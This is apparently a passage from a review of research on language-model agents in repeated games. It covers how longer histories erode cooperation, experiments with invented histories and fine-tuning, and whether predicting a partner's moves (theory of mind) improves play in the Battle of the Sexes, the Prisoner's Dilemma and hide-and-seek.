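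Punishing a defection requires memory. *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* notes that players who remember nothing can only use unconditional strategies. Remembering one round is enough for simple punishment, but theorists disagree about whether longer memory helps cooperation. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Cooperation in Society* describes research in which strategies that use several past rounds stabilised cooperation. In the simulations of *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (2023), players cooperated most when they judged their strategies by all their past payoffs instead of only the latest. By contrast, Horvath, Kovarik and Mengel's *Limited memory can be beneficial for the evolution of cooperation* found that less memory can favour cooperation in a model of players who learn from their neighbours on a network.

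### Where cooperation fell and where it held

With no history, cooperation rates were below 50% in 24 of the 28 model-game pairs. Two rounds of history raised most of these rates sharply, but longer histories lowered many of them again. The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves with histories of 2 and 80 rounds.

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game |
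|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.1 → 20.6 | 43.5 → 5.2 | 42.0 → 2.7 | 28.7 → 3.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 → 100 | 75.4 → 4.0 | 92.8 → 12.6 | 92.7 → 7.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100 → 100 | 74.0 → 53.0 | 70.3 → 35.3 | 51.2 → 9.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 96.9 → 85.3 | 74.9 → 50.3 | 25.2 → 16.6 | 37.8 → 34.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100 → 100 | 82.6 → 45.8 | 99.2 → 100 | 45.0 → 2.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 → 100 | 99.8 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 50.8 → 6.9 |
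| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 100 → 100 | 99.2 → 97.9 | 88.9 → 8.0 | 98.0 → 98.3 |

The researchers call 18 of the pairs "cursed" and the other ten "immune", defining immune pairs as those where cooperation stayed at 95% or above at all history lengths. That description is slightly too generous, because it leaves out histories of zero and one round, and Qwen in the Trust Game dropped to 90.2% with ten rounds. The cursed group is also mixed, and includes Mistral in the Trust Game, where cooperation fell by only three points.

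Half of the immune pairs come from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where five models cooperated in practically every round as soon as they could see one past round. Even their long records therefore contained almost only cooperation. These pairs show that a long record of cooperation does no harm, but not that the models could cope with a record of defection.

Early moves seem to matter a lot in the cursed pairs. With 40 rounds of history, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 34.2% cooperation in the Traveler's Dilemma, and the standard deviation over three runs was 46.6 points. One run of almost complete cooperation and two of almost complete defection would produce these figures. According to the researchers, a single stray defection provokes retaliation, and both moves then stay in the prompt for many rounds and encourage more defection.

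A low cooperation rate doesn't always mean a low payoff. In a version of the Trust Game without written reasoning, Llama 4 Scout cooperated only 54% of the time with one round of history but earned an average of 10 points a round, the same as under full cooperation. When one player exploits the other, the pair can still earn the same 20 points in total as when both cooperate. But the decline in cooperation with longer histories did lower payoffs. Gemma's average in the Trust Game fell from 8.59 with two rounds of history to 5.19 with 80.

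### Fewer cooperative words, not more defensive ones

To find out why cooperation fell, the researchers counted how often words from two lists appeared in the agents' written reasoning. One list had defensive words such as "betray", "risk" and "punish", which they call paranoia words, and the other had cooperative words such as "trust", "mutual" and "forgive". The table shows how often each kind appeared per 1,000 words when the agents had 2 rounds of history and when they had 80. The paranoia ratio is the defensive word count divided by the combined count for both lists.

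| Model | Defensive words | Cooperative words | Paranoia ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 14.4 → 12.9 | 35.6 → 15.3 | 0.29 → 0.49 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.9 → 9.4 | 16.8 → 10.7 | 0.52 → 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 17.5 → 16.9 | 23.8 → 19.1 | 0.47 → 0.54 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.5 → 12.3 | 30.4 → 28.3 | 0.29 → 0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.2 → 10.7 | 42.0 → 37.9 | 0.22 → 0.25 |

This resolves an apparent contradiction. In the abstract, the researchers link the breakdown to fading forward-looking intent "rather than rising paranoia", yet one of their figures shows the paranoia ratio going up. The ratio rises because cooperative words become rarer. The defensive words themselves became slightly less frequent in four of the five models. (The published ratios don't follow exactly from the published counts, perhaps because of how the researchers averaged over games, but the counts give a rising ratio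 too.)

Given these counts, longer records probably don't simply fill the reasoning with talk of betrayal. The counts don't rule out retaliation, because an agent can retaliate without using any of these words. In one late round with 80 rounds of history, GPT-OSS-20B wrote down the previous round's result, in which everyone had defected, and then defected again.

In another count, the researchers compared forward-looking terms such as "future" and "reputation" with terms about risk and past patterns. With 80 rounds of history, forward-looking terms made up 50% of the total in the immune pairs and 34% in the cursed ones. But the forward-looking list includes "maintain cooperation" and "continue cooperation", which an agent is much more likely to write if everyone has been cooperating, so the difference could be a result of cooperation as well as a cause.

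### Training a model to look ahead

The researchers tried to separate cause from effect by training Mistral 7B on 1,751 samples of reasoning from the public goods game. They chose samples that dwelt on the future, without selecting for the move at the end. These are Mistral's cooperation rates with 80 rounds of history:

| Game | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
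| Prisoner's Dilemma | 85.3% | 100% | 14.7 |
| Public goods | 50.3% | 99.9% | 49.6 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% | 79.3 |
| Trust Game | 34.8% | 100% | 65.2 |

The experiment shows that Mistral can cooperate with such a long record in its prompt. The model probably didn't just learn to repeat a label, because the cooperative move was A0 in the training game but A3 in the Traveler's Dilemma, where A0 is the lowest claim. The transfer to the other two games is weaker evidence, because their prompts in the appendix also use A0 for cooperation.

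It remains unclear whether the model learned to weigh future payoffs or to cooperate whatever its partner does. Of the samples that passed the filter for forward-looking style, 98% ended in cooperation. When both copies cooperate from the start, their record stays free of defections, so the trained model rarely had to deal with old ones. Pairing it with a persistent defector would have helped to distinguish the two possibilities, because a model that weighs future payoffs should eventually stop cooperating with such a partner, while one that cooperates unconditionally would keep cooperating and be exploited.

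### Agents with unequal memories

In another test, an agent with two rounds of history played the Trust Game with a copy of itself that had 80 rounds. Both were in the same game, so a worse run of events for one of them can't explain a difference between their cooperation rates.

| Model | Both see 2 rounds | Both see 80 | Mixed pair: agent with 2 | Mixed pair: agent with 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
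| Gemma 3 12B | 51.2% | 9.5% | 38.0% | 17.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7% | 3.4% | 22.3% | 5.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45.2% | 2.0% | 32.3% | 4.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.8% | 34.8% | 40.7% | 30.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.1% | 6.1% | 32.2% | 12.9% |

The agent with the longer memory cooperated less than its partner in every mixed pair, by 10 to 28 points. In four of the five pairs, the partner also cooperated less than it would have with another short-memory agent. However, the short-memory agent was always Player 1, and this game's payoffs depend on the player's role, so the role may account for part of the gap. Repeating the games with the memories swapped would have shown whether it does.

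The evidence that distrust spreads is less consistent in the public goods game. With GPT-OSS-20B, group cooperation fell from 47% to 28% when one of the three agents had a long memory and to 16% when two did. Cooperation also fell in Mistral's groups. In Llama 4 Scout's groups, it rose from 83% to 89% with one long-memory agent and 90% with two, but was only 46% when all three had long memories.

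### Replacing the record with invented cooperation

A long history also makes a long prompt, and models sometimes handle long prompts badly. To test this explanation, the researchers kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced the older ones with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The most recent rounds were still real. These are the cooperation rates in the Trust Game:

| Model | 2 real rounds only | 78 invented, 2 real | 70 invented, 10 real | 40 invented, 40 real | 80 real |
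|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 51.2% | 84.0% | 46.0% | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7% | 36.3% | 26.4% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45.0% | 87.9% | 70.8% | 11.6% | 2.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.8% | 45.4% | 32.7% | 28.5% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.8% | 97.4% | 65.8% | 31.6% | 6.9% |

This test is the clearest of them and rules out prompt length as the main cause, since prompts of the same length produced cooperation rates of 7% and 97% in Llama 3.3. Every model also cooperated more with 78 invented rounds and two real ones than with the two real ones alone, so the invented rounds raised cooperation by supplying false good memories as well as by removing bad ones. A long record of cooperation probably makes a recent defection look like an exception.

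The researchers also tried invented histories that mixed full cooperation with full defection in the Traveler's Dilemma. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 42% of the time after an invented history of pure cooperation and 3% after a mixed one. Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout cooperated 100% of the time after both. The researchers count this as resistance to bad evidence, but they based the mixture on moves from the original games. If they used each model's own moves, these two models would have seen almost no defections, because they had cooperated in every round when given 80 rounds of history.

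### Without written reasoning

Finally, the researchers told the agents to output only their move. With 80 rounds of history, this instruction raised cooperation in 17 of the 28 pairs, made no difference in seven and lowered it in four. The largest increase was for Llama 3.3 in the Trust Game, from 6.9% to 100%. Qwen's cooperation in the Traveler's Dilemma rose from 8.0% to 85.2%.

The exceptions are also large. Gemma's contributions in the public goods game fell from 53% to zero, and Llama 4 Scout's cooperation in the Traveler's Dilemma fell from 100% to 67%. Written reasoning therefore doesn't always make defection more likely. A model that answers immediately may give the same habitual answer whatever the record contains, and that answer can be cooperative in one game and selfish in another.

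Written reasoning is not necessary for the decline either. When the models were told to output only their move, lengthening the history from 2 to 80 rounds still reduced GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate from 97% to 25% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and GPT-OSS-120B's from 91% to 2% in the Trust Game. However, both models are built to reason before they answer, and the instruction may not have stopped them from doing so.

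The results for a history of three rounds look odd. Without written reasoning, Gemma contributed to the public pot 79% of the time with that history length and never contributed at any other length. Several other models also jump at three rounds to about the values they had with written reasoning. A mix-up of prompts would explain this but wouldn't affect the comparison at 80 rounds.

### Outdated evidence or accurate evidence?

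Old defections could reduce cooperation in two ways. The partner may have since become willing to cooperate, which would make the defections outdated evidence, like the expired facts in the memory tests. Or the partner may still be defecting, in which case the evidence is accurate and the agent is retaliating.

The second explanation fits the data better. When two copies of Gemma saw 80 rounds of the Trust Game, they defected nine times out of ten, so an agent that expected defection was usually right. In round 256 of one game, a Gemma agent noted that its partner kept defecting and decided to keep defecting too. The invented histories also support this explanation. If old defections were hiding a recent improvement, replacing the oldest 40 rounds with cooperation should have raised cooperation a lot. It raised Gemma's rate by one point and Llama 4 Scout's by nine, while Mistral's fell, so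 the latest 40 rounds were enough by themselves to discourage cooperation.

Evidence that accurately predicts a partner's next move can still mislead an agent about how that partner would respond to cooperation. With 20 rounds of history, one GPT-OSS-20B agent in the public goods game resolved to contribute only after both other players had contributed in the same round. If all three copies follow this rule, none of them ever starts contributing. Each agent correctly predicts that the others will keep their points, but never learns that they are also waiting for others to contribute first.

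Nobody changed a partner's strategy halfway through these games, so the experiments don't test how the agents handle outdated evidence. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) includes such a change, in a cooperative survival game where three copies of a model and a scripted teammate solved puzzles to escape. Agents could pay a coin to check a puzzle that a teammate had answered. In one condition, the teammate made a mistake in the first game and none in the next ten. Claude Opus 4.6 made 2.1 checks per game with this teammate, compared with 1.3 if the teammate had never failed and 4.9 if the agents remembered nothing from earlier games. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made about 2.2 checks with or without the early mistake.

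The timing of the mistakes mattered more than their number. After two mistakes in adjacent games, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the teammate who had made them. When the same two mistakes were far apart, the share was 24%, even though one of them was more recent. Chen suggests that the agents keep a brief description of each teammate from game to game, and that two mistakes in a row are enough to change it to "unreliable". Outdated evidence can thus have lasting effects, though here it made agents cautious towards a teammate rather than vindictive towards a rival.

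Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues examined accurate evidence more directly in *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*. Four models played 20 rounds with a partner who always defected. After 14 rounds, the researchers either deleted the partner's defections from the agent's record or cut the record to the last three or seven rounds. Cooperation fell by 4 to 7 points, about as much as when they deleted nothing. Showing fewer rounds could hardly have helped, because the partner defected in every round and an agent that resumed cooperating would have scored lower.

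After the researchers deleted the defections, cooperation dropped by 9.3 points among agents that had written reflections on the game and by 0.8 points among agents that had not. Monoli and colleagues point out that the old reflections stayed in the prompt, so agents could still read the conclusion "this partner defects" after the evidence for it was gone. But the differences are small, and cooperation also dropped by 6 points among agents that had never seen a history.

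### Forgetting as forgiveness

Many people in repeated games cooperate if their partner cooperated in at least half of the rounds they remember. Suppose two players who use this rule have been defecting for a long time, and one starts cooperating to make peace. The partner will return to cooperation after one cooperative move if they remember two rounds, but only after 40 if they remember 80. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs above, the peacemaker gives up 100 points in the first case and 4,000 in the second.

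Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, classified 70–80% of their participants as following roughly this rule. They had 368 students play 150 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma in groups of eight, changing partners each round. The screen showed what both players had done in their most recent meetings, with the number shown ranging from zero to four by condition. Players were anonymous, so they could use only this record to remember a partner's past play. Without a history, cooperation fell to about 10%. It peaked at about 60% with two past meetings and was significantly lower with four.

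Ma and colleagues explain the peak with two opposing effects, which they combine in a formula for the probability that such a player cooperates:

(n/L)^(αL) · (1 − σ^L)

L is the number of meetings remembered, and n is the number in which the partner cooperated. The best fit to the experiment is α ≈ 0.10 and σ ≈ 0.30. If the partner has always cooperated, the probability is 91% with two meetings and 99% with four, so a longer memory makes good relationships more stable. If the partner has cooperated only half the time, the probability falls from 80% to 76%, because old defections weigh more heavily in a longer memory.

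*The Memory Curse* presents this work as evidence that an excessively long memory overwhelms people with noise and makes them hold grudges. The original result is milder, since the longest memory was four meetings and cooperation in every group with a memory still ended above 50%. The experiment supports the idea that forgetting can help people forgive, but it didn't test what a human player would do with a transcript of 80 rounds.

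Forgetting can also hurt a player, because a partner who defects, cooperates twice and defects again can repeatedly exploit someone who remembers only two rounds. No partner in *The Memory Curse* was designed to exploit short memories this way.

Cooperation fell even more steeply in a second experiment with a language model. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) placed 100 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents on a two-dimensional plane, where they could move around and play the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours. Each agent had a randomly assigned personality. Cooperation was 90% without memory, 26% when agents remembered one interaction with each neighbour, and 8% when they remembered three.

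Hishiki and colleagues' agents cooperated most with no memory, whereas most agents in *The Memory Curse* defected without it. This is probably because agents on the plane could always see their neighbours' current moves and walk away from defectors. The program also reversed 3% of moves at random, so even neighbours that tried to cooperate had some defections on their record. When the researchers left out the personalities, cooperation largely survived longer memories. How a model interprets the past therefore depends on the character the prompt gives it, as well as on the number of rounds it sees.

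### Copies of one model, without a model of the partner

Every game in *The Memory Curse* paired a model with copies of itself, so a model inclined to retaliate always met partners with the same inclination. A more forgiving partner might have broken the cycle of retaliation. A scripted tit-for-tat player would have shown whether the agents could restore cooperation with a partner certain to reciprocate.

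None of the seven models was at the frontier when the paper appeared, and Mistral 7B dates from 2023. The four stronger models in Chen's experiment learned from a reliable teammate's record and checked that teammate 60–85% less than they did without memory. Learning to trust a reliable teammate is a different skill from recovering after mutual defection, so the result doesn't show that stronger models avoid the decline in cooperation.

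The games may also have been shorter than the name of the longest setting suggests. One part of the paper describes games that actually had a 1% chance of ending after each round, so they would last about 100 rounds on average. An agent would then have had a full 80-round record for only a small part of most games. However, the published count of 378,000 pieces of reasoning fits games that all ran for 500 rounds.

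The agents had no theory-of-mind module either. They read the raw record and chose a move in the same answer. A module could replace 80 lines of defections with a hypothesis the agent could test, such as "this partner will cooperate if I do so first". It could also reduce those lines to "this partner always defects" and keep that conclusion after the evidence had left the prompt, as the reflections in Monoli and colleagues' experiment appear to have done. Hypothetical Minds would be a natural agent for testing the effect of a module.

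## Repeated games and hide-and-seek: from a belief about the partner to a good move

In the simplest theory-of-mind module, the harness prompts the language model before each move to predict what the partner will do next, adds the prediction to the prompt and then requests a move. In small repeated games with scripted players, researchers can calculate the best reply to each player, so they can check the prediction and the move separately.

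### Taking turns in the Battle of the Sexes

Akata, Schulz and colleagues tested this predict-first prompting on GPT-4 in *Playing repeated games with large language models*. Their study appeared in 2025, but its models (GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two older OpenAI models) are several generations behind the current ones.

One of their games is the Battle of the Sexes. A couple wants to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet, and each has to choose without knowing the other's choice. Each cell lists the agent's payoff first.

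| | Partner picks football | Partner picks ballet |
|---|---|---|
| Agent picks football | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| Agent picks ballet | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

Both players want to meet, but each earns more by meeting at its own favourite option. People who play this game repeatedly often take turns. Akata and colleagues therefore wrote a partner program that alternates between the two options, starting with the agent's favourite. Over ten rounds, an agent that alternates with it earns 85 points. GPT-4 picked its own favourite every time, so it met the partner in only half the rounds and earned 50.

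GPT-4 could predict the alternation, however. When the researchers asked it for the partner's next move, it answered correctly from the fifth round on. It did so from the third round when they showed it the same record as an outside observer.

When GPT-4 was asked for the prediction before its move, it took turns from the fifth round on. This raised the share of rounds in which the players met from 50% to 80%, and GPT-4's score to 71.

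With other partners, the agent coordinated by giving way. One partner program always chose its own favourite. Plain GPT-4 met it in 60% of rounds and earned 42 points, while the version that first predicted its partner's move met it in 90% and earned 63. The partner gained more, going from 60 points to 90. When two copies of GPT-4 both predicted first, they met in every round, but always at the first player's favourite, so the first player earned 100 points and the second 70. Predicting helped the agents meet but didn't lead them to share the advantage. These rates seem to come from single games of ten rounds, not from averages over many games.

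Some later models coordinate without this help. *FAIRGAME* (2025) reports that agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly by the end of a repeated Battle of the Sexes. GPT-4o did moderately well, and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated.

### GPT-4 with human partners

Akata and colleagues also had 195 people play ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes and ten of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each person played both games with plain GPT-4 or both with the version that predicted first. The researchers told them that the other player might be a person or an artificial agent.

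In the Battle of the Sexes, people coordinated more often with the version of GPT-4 that predicted first, and they scored significantly higher with it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players cooperated slightly more often when GPT-4 predicted first, but people's scores did not change detectably. People were also more likely to think the predicting version was human. The published comparison covers the participants' scores but not GPT-4's, so some of the gain in the Battle of the Sexes may again come from GPT-4 giving way.

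What GPT-4 learned about its partner could make it cooperate more or less. In the researchers' Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 8 points each and mutual defection 5, while a lone defector gets 10 and the other player gets nothing. One scripted partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, but GPT-4 never cooperated again after the first round. When the researchers told it in advance exactly what this partner would do, GPT-4 exploited the partner by defecting in all ten rounds, which earns 95 points, the most possible. When they told it instead that players sometimes make mistakes, which could excuse the partner's defection, it started cooperating again.

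### What a next-move prediction can achieve

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, studies a version of predict-first prompting in which an agent names its partner's most likely next move and then plays the best reply to it. Kang proves that if all players do this and their predictions become accurate, they eventually reach an equilibrium of the single round. In such an equilibrium, no player could have earned more in that round by changing only its own move.

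In the Battle of the Sexes, meeting at the football and meeting at the ballet are both equilibria of this kind, so players can follow the rule and still take turns. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting always scores higher within a single round, so mutual defection is the only such equilibrium, and an agent that followed the rule strictly would defect whatever it predicted. GPT-4 cooperated slightly more with people after predicting their moves, so it can't have followed the rule strictly.

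To sustain cooperation, an agent needs to model the partner's whole strategy, including what the partner would do after each of the agent's possible moves. Kang compared the two approaches in five repeated games with copies of Qwen 3.5-27B and reports that the results matched the theory.

Naming only the most likely move also discards its probability. Suppose the partner in the Battle of the Sexes has a 55% chance of choosing ballet. An agent that predicts ballet and goes there earns an expected 0.55 × 7 = 3.85 points, but it would earn an expected 0.45 × 10 = 4.5 by choosing football. With these payoffs, ballet is the better choice only if the partner's chance of choosing it exceeds 10/17, about 59%.

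### Literal and functional theory of mind

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most theory-of-mind tests for language models measure the wrong ability. They call predicting another player's behaviour "literal theory of mind" and adapting to that player "functional theory of mind". They score predictions by accuracy and adaptation by regret, the number of points an agent loses compared with the best possible play against the same player. People who can predict someone usually use the prediction when they act, but language models often don't, which Van Duijn and colleagues call the knowing–doing gap.

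The clearest example is a rock-paper-scissors opponent that plays the same move for 100 rounds. Llama 2 70B without chat training predicted this opponent correctly 97% of the time, but it scored 0.97 points a round below perfect play. Random moves would have scored 1.00 below perfect play. If the model had always played the best reply to its own predictions, it would have scored only 0.05 below.

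Riemer and colleagues then tried to close the gap with different prompts. They used the Battle of the Sexes and the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as Akata and colleagues and partners that always repeat one move. The table shows how many points Llama 3 70B lost per round. The last row gives the result for a simple program that learns by trial and error without knowing the payoffs in advance.

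| What the prompt included | Rock-paper-scissors | Battle of the Sexes | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 0.44 | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| The model's own prediction | 0.26 | 1.61 | 0.55 |
| The other player's actual next move | 0.24 | 1.34 | 0.84 |
| The actual move and a reminder to maximise points | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| The same, without the record of past rounds | 1.28 | 2.06 | 0.21 |
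| Simple learning program | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

Predicting the partner's move first helped Llama 3 in two of the games but not in the Battle of the Sexes, where it had helped GPT-4. Llama 3 lost 1.34 points a round even when the prompt stated the partner's actual next move and the model only had to pick the same option.

More accurate predictions didn't lead to better play either. The researchers obtained predictions in two ways, by having the model write an answer and by comparing the probabilities it gave to the possible moves. In all three games, the second method was more accurate, but Llama 3 played worse with it. In the Battle of the Sexes, accuracy rose from 85% to 89%, but the loss grew from 1.61 to 3.44 points a round.

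In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best reply to a partner who never changes is always to defect, so the measure counts every cooperative move as a mistake. Llama 3 improved from 1.00 to 0.55 when it predicted first, which means that it defected more. A perfect score for functional theory of mind would require exploiting a partner who always cooperates. Riemer and colleagues recognise this risk and argue that the measure can also show how far a model exploits others.

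With a tit-for-tat partner, constant defection costs about 3 points a round, because the players get 5 each instead of 8. Predicting first didn't help any of the three models that Riemer and colleagues tested with this partner:

| Model | Points lost without prediction | Points lost with prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 2.77 | 2.76 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2.58 | 2.67 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.07 | 1.67 |

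Given Kang's analysis, this is the expected result for agents that reply only to the next move. Adding three worked examples of good reasoning to the prompt cut Mistral Large 2's loss to 0.42, but Llama 3 still lost 2.57 with such examples.

In rock-paper-scissors, a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite gap. It lost only 0.07 points a round against opponents that repeated one move, although only 64% of its predictions were correct. An agent can apparently adapt without being able to state a good prediction. The paper also reports that this model lost 4.79 points a round with the tit-for-tat partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This appears to be an error, because no sequence of moves can lose much more than 3 points a round with that partner.

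### Information that the models did not use

A model's internal activity may also contain information about its partner that doesn't appear in its output. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for such information in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played repeated two-option games with randomly drawn payoffs. Their partner chose between the options with fixed probabilities, which the models had to infer from its past moves.

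The researchers trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to read these probabilities from the language models' activity just before they moved. The probe's estimates were more accurate than the language models' own statements. The best reply to those estimates would have earned more than the language models' actual moves in about 95% of games.

This doesn't require the models to have formed a sophisticated belief. In these games, the partner's strategy is close to the frequencies of its past moves, and a probe given only the record of play did nearly as well. The result mainly shows that an agent could have beaten the models by counting the partner's moves and choosing its own move based on the count.

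Sobotka and colleagues then wrote the decoded estimates into the prompt. The models changed their moves considerably but did not reliably earn more. The researchers call this a belief–action gap. Unlike the gap Goel and colleagues measured in kitchens, it doesn't involve an outdated plan.

The models also gave new evidence less weight as the game went on. By the tenth round, the changes in their internal estimates matched those that Bayes' rule prescribes less than half as well as at the start. The partners in these games never changed strategy, but an agent that updates this weakly would be slow to notice if one did.

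### Hide-and-seek against opponents with known beliefs

Researchers can rarely check a model's beliefs about another player's beliefs, because nobody knows what the other player really believes. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) avoided this problem by using computer programs as opponents. They tested GPT-5.4, which is much newer than the models above, and several smaller models.

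The game is a zero-sum version of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. In each round, both players pick a place at the same time. The seeker wins a point if the places match and loses one if they differ, and the hider gets the opposite. A full match lasts 50 rounds.

The most important opponents are programs with an explicit order of theory of mind. An order-0 program estimates how often the agent picks each place, while order-1 and order-2 programs also model how the agent learns about them. At every step, the researchers can see the probability that the program assigns to the agent's next choice. If a seeker program assigns a high probability to the agent hiding on the left, it will probably look there, so the agent should hide on the right.

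In one test, GPT-5.4 made 54 decisions at fixed points in six recorded matches. It made each decision once with its own estimate of the opponent's belief in the prompt and once with the true belief. The true belief raised its agreement with the best action from 36 of 54 decisions (66.7%) to 52 (96.3%). The error of its forecasts of the opponent's move fell from 0.043 to 0.015. (These errors are averages of the squared difference between the estimated and the true probability.)

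GPT-5.4's score depended on the content of the belief, and a wrong belief lowered it. GPT-5.4 scored 0.19 points lower per decision with its own estimate than with the true belief, and 0.30 points lower with a belief taken from an unrelated match. A simple rule is enough to turn the opponent's belief into a good move in this game, so the test shows that GPT-5.4 can use a correct belief, but not that it can work one out.

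A separate test of 24 matches shows that GPT-5.4 has trouble working out what its opponent believes. It saw the record of play and estimated the opponent's belief. Its error was 0.027 (typically about 16 percentage points), compared with 0.013 (about 11 points) for always answering 50%. That constant guess was hard to beat because the opponents' beliefs usually stayed fairly close to 50%.

Asking GPT-5.4 for the belief along with the forecast didn't clearly improve the forecast. The forecast error was 0.064 without the belief question and 0.059 with it, a difference well within the uncertainty. A small predictor trained on other matches of this game had an error of 0.019 with the same records, so the records contained useful information. However, that predictor had been trained on the same kinds of opponent, and GPT-5.4 had not.

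In a pilot of only six matches, Xie and colleagues also let GPT-5.4 keep its earlier reports as a memory, with mixed results. When the model wrote its most detailed reports and kept them, its belief error was still higher than that of the constant guess (0.028 versus 0.012). The prompt already included the full record of play, so the old reports added no evidence about the opponent and could only preserve the model's earlier conclusions, including the wrong ones.

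### A structured answer in live play

In the live matches, Xie and colleagues compared two answer formats. The model either gave only its move or first named the opponent's strategy, the opponent's likely next move and the best reply to that move.

Against the order-2 opponent, the structured format raised GPT-5.4's score as hider by 9.0 points per match (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 14.1), or between four and five more rounds won out of 50. Its score as seeker rose by 1.7 points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 4.5), so the format may have made no difference there. GPT-5.4 played these matches with extended reasoning switched off, unlike in the belief tests, so the written steps may have partly replaced that reasoning.

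Xie and colleagues don't explain why the format helped in one role but not clearly in the other. Records from the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B show one way roles can matter. Its stated best reply fitted its prediction in 96% of decisions as hider but only 39% as seeker. It apparently tended to choose the place it did not expect the opponent to pick, which is right for a hider but wrong for a seeker. GPT-5.4 probably doesn't have this problem, since it always chose the reply that fitted its prediction in a check of 54 decisions for each of three formats.

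The structured format can also hurt performance. Against an opponent that repeats its move after a win and switches after a loss, the format lowered Qwen2.5 32B's score by 27 points as seeker and 32 as hider. The comparison is rough because it uses older runs with different settings and the hider's prompt contained a confusing instruction, but the drop is very large in both roles. A model can beat this opponent by reacting to the last result, and having to name a strategy first may have interfered with this.

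Consistent reasoning doesn't guarantee good play either. One training run rewarded Qwen2.5 7B for accurate forecasts and for making its steps agree with one another. The steps then agreed more than 99% of the time, so the model was following its predictions. But those predictions were worse than a constant guess, with an error of 0.117 compared with 0.078, and the model lost an average of 4.4 points per match.

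### When the question is worth asking

Against the alternating partner in the Battle of the Sexes, an agent that always picks its favourite earns 50 points in ten rounds. One that follows its predictions earns 85 if they are all right and nothing if they are all wrong. If each prediction is right with probability p, its expected score is 85p. By this rough calculation, following the predictions scores higher on average than always picking the favourite only if p exceeds 50/85, or about 59%. In the household experiment, where most predictions about the partner were wrong, making them compulsory lowered the agents' success.

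If the agent predicts correctly but ignores the prediction, the score stays at 50 and the extra model call is wasted. In games where the best reply follows directly from the prediction, the harness can prevent this by having ordinary code choose the move. Riemer and colleagues' results suggest how much this could help. With predict-first prompting, Mixtral predicted its partner correctly 97% of the time in the Battle of the Sexes but lost 2.08 points a round. The best replies to the same predictions would have lost 0.18. Code would help GPT-5.4 less in hide-and-seek, because its moves already fit its predictions and the predictions themselves are the weakness.

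In the Prisoner's Dilemma, such code would choose defection every time. With a tit-for-tat partner, that earns far less than steady cooperation, even if every prediction is right. The agent therefore needs to predict what the partner will do next if the agent cooperates now, and what the partner will do if the agent defects. The harness could then compare the total payoffs before choosing a move. These predictions are harder to check, because the agent sees the partner's reaction only to the move it actually made.

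## Bargaining and group dilemmas: who gains when agents reason about others

An agent that can predict a partner's reactions may discover that the partner will reciprocate cooperation or tolerate exploitation. Both are possible in bargaining games, because the players gain by reaching a deal but disagree about how to divide the gain.

### Greedy, fair and selfless bargainers

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or refuses. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025), pairs of language-model agents played this game with $10. Normally, a refusal ends the game and both players get nothing. In this version, a refusal led to a new offer, and the players got nothing only if they hadn't agreed after five rounds, so a responder could refuse four offers without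 penalty.

The prompt set each agent's character separately from its way of reasoning. One line told the agent that it was a greedy, fair or selfless person. The researchers call these "prosocial beliefs", but they work more like goals. Before each move, the agent then used one of five methods:

- No reasoning: it moved straight away.
- Step by step: it reasoned freely.
- Zero-order: it described its own beliefs, desires and intentions.
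- First-order: it described those of its partner.
- Both: it described its own and its partner's.

Both players in a game used the same method. Six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, played 2,700 games.

Yadav and colleagues measured closeness to human play as the distance from ranges they had derived from earlier experiments, and didn't run the game with people themselves. A greedy proposer should open by claiming at least 70% of the money, a fair one 50% and a selfless one at most 30%. Selfless play is rare in the human experiments, so they defined it as the opposite of greedy play.

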